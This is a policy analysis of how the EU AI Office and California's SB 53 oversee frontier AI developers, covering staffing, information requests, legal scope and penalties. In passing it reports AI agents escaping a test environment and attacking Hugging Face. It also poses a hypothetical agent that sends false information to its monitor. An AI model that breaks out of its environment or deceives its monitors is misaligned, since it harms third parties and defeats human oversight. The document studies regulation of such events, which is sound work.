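The AI Office also pays outside organisations to develop tests and assess models. In 2025 it prepared a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of them each deal with one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
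- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI and society affect each other.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN contract. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors add further expertise. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026), over three years the group will work out how a model could help someone cause harm, build tests for those scenarios and assess frontier models. It will also brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and ways to reduce the risks.

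This gives the office specialist knowledge that it could hardly keep in a unit of 40 people. Few AI engineers know enough about dangerous pathogens to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a weapon. But the sums are modest. If all six contracts run for three years, they provide about €3 million a year, roughly enough to pay 30 people at the top of the office's salary range.

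Other EU bodies can help the AI Office without a tender. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which studies the algorithms of large online platforms. The Commission lists this centre among the AI Office's partners. Experience with recommendation algorithms is useful for designing experiments and handling company data, but it does not qualify someone to test a model for biological risks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the office's parent department.

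### Evaluators hired by developers

Developers of models with systemic risk also use external evaluators to help meet their duties under the Act and the Code of Practice. The AI Office has to decide how much weight to give these evaluators' findings, since a developer could choose a weak or friendly evaluator. It is therefore developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

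Experts from 19 organisations discussed proposed requirements for outside evaluators at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office wants evaluators to know the risk they are testing for and to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial independence. That score may be the hardest part to get right, because an evaluator can depend on a developer for income even if the developer never interferes with its work.

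On 27 November the office invited experts to another workshop, in January 2027, on "embedded evaluations". In these, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Some developers already allow this voluntarily. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should also see training data, logs from internal use, monitoring systems and incident records. It also asks how long they should stay, what they should be free to publish, and when a developer could delay or redact a report.

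Embedded evaluators could find problems that ordinary testing misses. With access to OpenAI's internal logs, they might have noticed its agents using unsanctioned message boards weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the Commission probably could not make a developer accept the whole arrangement. It can demand employee-level access when it evaluates a model, but the Act excludes research models not yet on the market, which are among the models embedded evaluators would most need to watch.

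Hungary has proposed placing the EU's own safety teams inside AI companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that access is necessary but not enough, because developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible while leaving them to developers. It would also help embedded evaluators, because a test log shows when testing stopped but not necessarily why the developer thought it had done enough.

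### Access to models in practice

Before August 2026, the AI Office could access a model only if its developer agreed. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had offered access to its newest model. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that Anthropic had met EU officials four or five times but had made no similar offer. Regnier called the exchanges with Anthropic good, but said it was too early to speculate about access. The Commission did not say what form OpenAI's access would take or whether it would lead to a formal evaluation.

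Officials most wanted to understand Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted after internal tests showed that it could find exploitable software bugs on a large scale. Agence Europe reported that by June the company had offered ENISA access. That could help the EU prepare for cyberattacks, but it did not necessarily let the AI Office test the model for other risks. At the end of July, The Next Web reported that the office still had trouble getting access and that the Commission had promised a blueprint for structured access as part of an action plan on cybersecurity and AI.

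Relying on goodwill favoured the less cooperative company. OpenAI exposed itself to scrutiny by volunteering access, while Anthropic could withhold a more worrying model without breaking any rule on access. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to compel both companies to provide access, but by late November the formal steps it had made public were requests for information. An open letter from three civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, urged the Commission to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

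### Whether the office is too small

Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May 2026 that the AI Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. One of them, the German conservative Axel Voss, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, Transformer reported. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. By comparison, Virkkunen promised that the Commission's team enforcing the Digital Services Act would reach 200 people by the end of 2025, according to a commentary in European Business Review.

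The UK government's testing team, the AI Security Institute, is much larger than the AI Office's. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. It can recruit people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs and pay more than the usual civil service rates. Its specialists can concentrate on research and testing because the institute has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce, whereas the AI Office's specialists also have to help build legal cases. The difference in testing capacity is therefore probably greater than the difference in staff numbers.

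In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen offered a partial defence, citing the safety unit's technical staff, support from ENISA and access to models, which would become mandatory in August. The office can also appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, and the Act requires developers to do much of the testing themselves. Few companies train frontier models, so even 40 people could give each of them regular attention.

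These are good reasons to think that the office can handle routine supervision and perhaps one or two serious investigations at a time, but they are less convincing for an emergency. Compulsory access solves the problem the office had with Mythos in the spring, but somebody still has to choose the tests, run them and judge the results. Outside experts take time to appoint, and Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own staff.

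Investigating the break-ins by their models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in the summer of 2026 would have severely tested the AI Safety unit. If the unit had dropped all other work and divided its staff equally, it would have had about ten people for each company. Anthropic alone had 141,006 test runs to search, and a regulator checking its findings would have needed to examine at least a sample of them. The open letter calls for the EU to build this kind of capacity so that it can verify what developers report about their computing power and evaluation results.

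## The AI Office's first information requests, August to December 2026

The European Commission first used its new powers over AI developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got them. It sent formal requests for information to companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Some requests were about the safety of the companies' most advanced models, and many more were about copyright. The Commission's earlier dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents had been informal.

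### Contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic in July

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission had about a day's warning at most. Anthropic had found its three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July, which left up to six days for a private briefing.

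Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog, also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* criticised the Commission for saying nothing in public after OpenAI's announcement. The alliance, which represents small technology companies, also pointed out that almost everything known about the attack came from the company responsible for it. The private briefings came from the same company, so they do not answer that objection.

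At the end of July the Commission still hoped to get the information it needed informally. Foo reported that one official said the two companies would send more information and the Commission would then see "if we need to follow up more formally". Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that another official said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

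Before August, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faced pressure in the other direction. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

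### The requests of 24 August

The date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models in their dealings with the EU, so he is well placed to know when the letters went out. Two press reports from Wednesday 26 August support his date. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, and Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* also reported the requests. Mills's (2026) *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* gives 1 September, which must be wrong because the press had reported the requests six days earlier.

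Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the safety requests went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission left out others because it had already been in close contact with them in the preceding months. A developer that received no safety request may therefore simply have answered the same questions earlier. The requests asked:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
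- how much access they give to external evaluators
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

Virkkunen said in October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Most of the questions concern ordinary company practice, but this one relates directly to the attack on Hugging Face. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

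The Commission sent the copyright requests to more than 30 companies, Euractiv reported. Many developers had published only a sketchy version of the required summary of their training data, or none at all. The recipients had either not published the summary or ignored the Commission's informal questions about copyright. The Commission already had some reason to suspect them of a breach, whereas it sent the safety requests mainly to find out what developers were doing.

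Accounts of the numbers differ slightly. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training, but did not say how many received questions on each. Euractiv's account is more plausible because few companies train models advanced enough to receive the safety questions. Most of the 30 or so companies probably received questions only about copyright.

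The Commission did not name the recipients in August. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). So Chinese developers that offer models in the EU have to answer to the AI Office as well as to their own regulators, though the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

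### What a "simple request" means

The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information", a phrase from older EU laws. Under competition rules and the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by formal decision. It can't fine a company for ignoring a simple request, but it can fine one that replies with incorrect or misleading information. A formal decision obliges the company to answer, so the Commission can also fine it for not answering. The company can challenge a formal decision in court.

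Articles 91 and 101 of the AI Act provide for only one kind of request and let the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with it. Virkkunen told Parliament in June that requests for information would become "mandatory" in August, Agence Europe reported.

According to Euractiv, if a developer does not answer a request, the Commission can send a new one and then fine the developer if it still gets no reply. This is probably how the Commission intends to proceed rather than a legal requirement, since Article 101 would allow a fine after the first unanswered request. The Commission has to prove intent or negligence, and a second request would help it do so in court, because a developer could hardly claim to have overlooked both.

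A developer risks more by giving a wrong answer than by answering late. The Commission would probably write again before fining a developer for silence, but nothing in either account suggests it would give a second chance to one that had given a misleading or incomplete answer. The maximum fine is the same in both cases. OpenAI's first public statement about the July attack left out that it learned of its agents' role by talking to Hugging Face. A similar omission in a formal reply could have led to a large fine.

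### Further questions about the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report of 14 October. Accounts differ on whether these were the August requests or new ones. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that dates the questions about the incidents to October.

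The Commission most likely asked about general safety practices in August and about the particular incidents starting in October. By then the incidents were also on the scientific panel's agenda. The panel's special meeting on 9 October dealt with models escaping human control, recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) and "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning), according to the Commission.

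Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. Some of the Commission's questions cover the same concerns. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

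The question about the number of incidents may be the most useful. Until October, the Commission mostly learned of incidents that developers chose to disclose. A developer now has to give a total and risks a fine if it knowingly or carelessly leaves some out. The AI Office cannot easily check this total without the developer's internal logs, but a whistleblower or a victim could later show that the total was wrong.

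### Whether the Act covers internal testing

All the incidents happened while developers were testing their models, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at that stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as the first test of the law's limits.

The argument against coverage starts from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the developer has placed the model on the market or put it into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He points out that OpenAI had not released the model and was evaluating it internally, while Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models already on the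 market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took the same view. Bot Mutiny reports that he told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and added that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape from a test meant its developer had put it into service. The Act's definitions support him, because a developer places a model on the market by supplying it for others to distribute or use in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply its prototype to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

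The Commission reads the exclusion more narrowly. One official told Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, which is presumably why the Commission asked both companies where the EU had been affected.

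The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. The test in Article 2(8) is whether the developer has released the model, and the article does not mention where any harm occurs. The Act does reach well beyond Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that it covers outputs used within the EU and affected people located there. Those rules determine which companies and places the Act covers, but they do not make its duties begin any earlier in a model's development.

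Article 2(8) also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, to which the Act does apply. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became a real-world test when the agents reached the internet, but this argument is weak too. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI intended its test to stay inside a closed environment. The argument might work slightly better against Anthropic, whose models had internet access from the start, but Anthropic also believed it was running a simulation.

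The Commission has a better argument for models that were already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, was already available in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) excludes only testing before release, so it does not cover further tests on a model the developer is already selling.

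OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in early or mid-July, after a delay at the US government's request, according to DW. The exact date matters because the attack's recorded actions ran from 9 to 13 July. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by 9 July, the Commission can say that OpenAI was testing a released model. If it arrived after 13 July, the whole attack took place before release. For Anthropic's three incidents, it also matters whether each Claude model had already been released.

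Even a favourable date would solve only part of the Commission's problem, because the unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack. The Commission could try to avoid this by focusing on how OpenAI managed risk rather than on what any one model did. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc writes. The Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement also lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must address.

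On the text alone, Scannell and Küsters have the stronger argument about models that were never released. The Commission has at least a respectable case on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that case would be strongest if it accused OpenAI of poorly assessing the risks of a released model. If the Commission instead claimed that OpenAI broke the Act simply because its agents escaped, OpenAI could invoke Article 2(8) in its defence.

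The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers might run fewer dangerous-capability tests if every experiment could lead to a fine. But Küsters argues that it leaves an important gap, because developers do their most demanding tests before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in normal service. He wants the Commission to explain, in the Code of Practice or in guidance on Article 55, how developers should report serious incidents from tests before release. Guidance could encourage developers to report, but it could not create a legal duty that the Act rules out.

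The Commission can ask questions despite this dispute, and the answers may show which models took part and when they reached the EU market.

### The position in December 2026

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

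As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against a developer of general-purpose models, ordered any measures, imposed any fines or announced a model evaluation. Press reports since October that the EU is "investigating" the two companies refer to the requests for information.

Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the civil society groups' open letter calling for full enforcement, Uuk reports. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to commit to a reading of Article 2(8) that the Court of Justice can later review. The developer would have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, so even proceedings opened in early December would be very unlikely to produce a fine before 2027.

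## Civil penalties under California's SB 53

Unlike the European Commission, California could already seek penalties from a developer when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because SB 53 had applied since January. Its penalty clause, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, is two sentences long. It sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that:

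- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires, or produces one that does not comply
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the clause has no scale, minimum or list of factors. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only a court can impose it. Unlike the Commission under the AI Act, the attorney general does not have to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. SB 53 also does not give the developer time to fix a breach before the state sues.

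### Documents, statements and incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

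The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a careless claim could therefore still owe a penalty.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but few incidents qualify. Most of the definition covers events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

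Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The state might have had a case for requiring a report on the grounds of deception, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive it. But the state would have needed to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and that this deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

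### Counting violations

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation or specify whether a continuing breach counts once or every day. If a developer published its framework 200 days late, the maximum penalty would be $1 million if the breach counted once and $200 million if it counted every day.

California's AI Transparency Act, an earlier law on identifying AI-generated content, avoids this problem. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* makes each day of a breach a separate violation, with a penalty of $5,000. A developer could argue that the Legislature knew how to write a daily penalty and chose not to write one into SB 53, and that courts can already consider the length of a breach when judging severity. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer probably has the better argument on whether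 each day counts as a separate violation.

The attorney general has a stronger case for counting documents and statements separately. The penalty clause refers to "a compliant document" and "a statement", so two missing reports would most naturally count as two violations.

Suppose a large developer releases a model without running a safety test it promised in its framework. It publishes the transparency report 30 days late. In the report it claims to have followed its framework, and it repeats the claim in a blog post and at a press conference.

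| Conduct | Violations if a delay counts once | Violations if each day counts |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the promised test | 1 | 1 |
| Publishing the report late | 1 | 30 |
| Making the false claim three times | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 34 |
| Maximum penalty | $5 million | $34 million |

If the court counted the three false claims as one violation, the maximum in the middle column would fall to $3 million. The court could also award much less than the maximum for each violation.

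### Proving that a developer broke its own framework

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover but lets each developer decide what to promise. If a developer promises to run a particular test before every release, the attorney general can try to prove that it did not. A promise to take "appropriate" precautions is much harder to enforce. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises.

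A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, concerned this kind of wording. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

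OpenAI acknowledged that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". A court might hold unclear wording against the company that wrote it, but courts are usually reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule.

If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this, so it relies on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. But in a penalty case the state would have the burden of proof, so the lack of a definitive test would help OpenAI.

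Developers can also change their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A developer could therefore weaken a commitment just before releasing a model and publish the new version afterwards. The state would then have to establish which version applied on the day of release.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had not announced a penalty action under SB 53 against OpenAI or any other developer. When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, he sought penalties under the Unfair Competition Law instead.

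### Powers that SB 53 does not give

SB 53 does not let any state agency test a model, stop its release or order a developer to reduce a risk. A developer could tell Cal OES that its internal use of a model posed a catastrophic risk and keep using it without violating SB 53, unless the developer's own framework ruled that out. The penalty clause does not provide for injunctions either, so an attorney general who wants a court to stop dangerous conduct has to rely on another law.

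SB 53's civil penalties do not apply to frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was $500 million or less in the previous calendar year. These developers still have to publish a shorter transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". But the revenue test could also exempt a company at the frontier, such as a startup that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a model above the law's computing threshold before it had many customers.

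Private parties cannot sue a developer for breaking SB 53's publication and reporting rules, according to the National Law Review. In November 2026, four advocacy groups instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They are asking for a court order against the companies and could not collect SB 53's penalties even if they won.

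### Remedies for whistleblowers

Under a separate part of SB 53, employees can sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or violation. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

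An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can issue a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the rules, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. The court must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up.

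Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, describes the relief for whistleblowers who face retaliation as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. Those are the only remedies SB 53 itself creates, but the law also preserves employees' rights under California's general whistleblower statute, which protects staff whom SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't cover. The attorney general cannot seek the $1 million penalty for retaliation, because the penalty clause covers only the publication, reporting and framework rules.

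Legislators removed contractors from the protected group before passing the bill. The change excludes staff at outside testing companies such as Irregular, who may see a problem before the developer does.

### The cut from $10 million to $1 million

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

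In mid-July 2025 the bill still had an unspecified civil penalty, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators then set the maximum at $10 million and, by early September, cut it to $1 million. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the cut among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Technology and business groups had opposed the bill or demanded amendments, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

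Two other changes probably weakened the state's ability to enforce the law more than the lower maximum penalty did. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety rules and send the attorney general a summary, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The audits would have given the state evidence on whether a developer had broken those rules, which would be hard to prove in a case like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

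The other change narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July 2025 version covered any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and repair its systems, so under that wording the state could have argued that OpenAI had to report the attack. The final version covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

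### Penalties in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally set much higher penalties in its RAISE Act, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to CCIA, the American association to which CCIA Europe belongs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment brought it closer to California's law, IAPP reports. The agreed maximums were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Repeat violations therefore carry a higher maximum penalty in New York than in California.

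Illinois enacted a law based on the other two states' laws in mid-2026, according to KPMG. Its emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the state attorney general. A developer that operates in all three states could face a separate case in each over the same conduct, which would raise the total penalty somewhat.

### Whether $1 million can deter a large developer

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The $34 million in the example above would be 0.17% of its annual revenue. Postponing the release of an important model could easily cost the company more than that, so the penalty alone would give it little reason to disclose a test result that might delay the release.

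Supporters can answer that the law was never meant to work mainly through large penalties. The Legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency" and wanted the government and the public to have timely, accurate information about frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more of developers than adopting a safety plan of their choice and being honest about it.

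The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex offers some support for this defence. The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published its framework and a safety report on the model. Publishing these documents costs a large developer little, so a $1 million penalty and some bad publicity are probably enough to make it publish. Once the documents are public, researchers, journalists and investors can check them, and the attorney general can use any false claims in them in a case under another law.

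The defence is much weaker when a developer lies or hides an incident. A transparency law depends on accurate disclosures, and developers have the strongest reasons to mislead when the truth would be most damaging. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for filing a document late as for lying about catastrophic risk. Legislators could raise the maximum for deliberate deception, and SB 53 would still be a transparency law.

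OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who said the request might partly reflect a real wish to prevent a catastrophe, but that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for competitors to catch up.

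## Staff and expertise in California's emergency and attorney general's offices

Governor Gavin Newsom proposed ten posts to carry out SB 53 in his 2026–27 budget. Two were for Cal OES, which receives developers' reports, and eight were for the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. By comparison, the two EU units that enforce the AI Act had 71 staff at the end of July 2026.

### What Cal OES receives

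Cal OES runs one channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential one for large frontier developers to submit summaries of internal risks. Both start from a portal on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which deals with cyberattacks.

Under SB 53, an incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review those from the public. It must restrict the internal-risk summaries to staff who need to see them. The public cannot obtain the reports or the summaries under the state's public records law.

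Cal OES may pass incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

Cal OES can also accept federal reporting rules in place of California's if they are substantially equivalent or stricter, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. A developer that follows those federal rules also meets its duty in California. The federal rules do not have to require reports to the state, so Cal OES could lose direct information about incidents by using this power.

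### From the developer to the attorney general

Suppose a developer's engineers discover on 1 March that one of its agents, while doing ordinary coding work, has been sending false information to the system that monitors it.

1. The developer decides whether this is a critical safety incident. Deception of this kind counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the developer's researchers have to work out why the agent did it and how dangerous the behaviour could become.
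2. If they decide that it counts, the developer must report it to Cal OES by 16 March. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
3. Cal OES reviews the report. The reviewer has to judge from a brief description whether the developer's explanation is plausible, whether other companies' models might do the same, and whether anyone needs to act quickly. SB 53 gives the reviewer no power to demand logs or test the model.
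4. Cal OES decides whether to forward the report. It can send it to the attorney general but does not have to.
5. The attorney general decides whether the developer broke the law, for example by reporting late or ignoring a promise in its safety framework. To prove this in court, the state needs people who can interpret the developer's records and explain them to a judge.

The developer makes the most important technical judgement, which is whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that the incident does not, Cal OES will probably never hear of it unless an employee or an outsider comes forward. The public channel helps most when a model has harmed someone outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, could have used it in July.

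### Posts and money

The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's budget requests for SB 53 and two other recent AI laws. AB 979 requires Cal OES to write a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity, and AB 853 amends the AI Transparency Act.

| Agency | Law | Posts requested | Money in 2026–27 | Money in 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
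| Cal OES | SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 |
| Cal OES | AB 979 | 2 | $717,000 | $463,000 |
| Department of Justice | SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Department of Justice | AB 853 | 4 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The two posts for SB 53 are about 0.1% of the 1,914 posts Cal OES has in the same budget proposal. The proposal also included three posts and $668,000 for another new duty, helping cities and counties plan how to rescue pets during evacuations. The $618,000 for SB 53 was for setting up the two reporting channels, and the agenda does not mention money for testing models or hiring outside experts.

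It is also unclear what kind of staff the Department of Justice wanted for its eight SB 53 posts. In a separate request in the same agenda, the department asked for two lawyers, a legal secretary and money for consultants, including software experts, to bring lawsuits over illegal online gambling. It expected this team to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle perhaps three to five cases at once. A case against a frontier developer would probably need a larger team, since the developer can afford many more lawyers and understands the evidence better than the state does.

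California's budget year begins on 1 July, so money for these posts could not arrive until six months after SB 53 took effect, about a week before OpenAI's agents began their attack. In March the committee's staff recommended leaving the SB 53 requests open for a later decision. The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved the request for AB 853, but it is unclear how many of the ten SB 53 posts the final budget paid for or how many the agencies have filled. The Department of Technology, which has a smaller role under SB 53, has no known budget for it.

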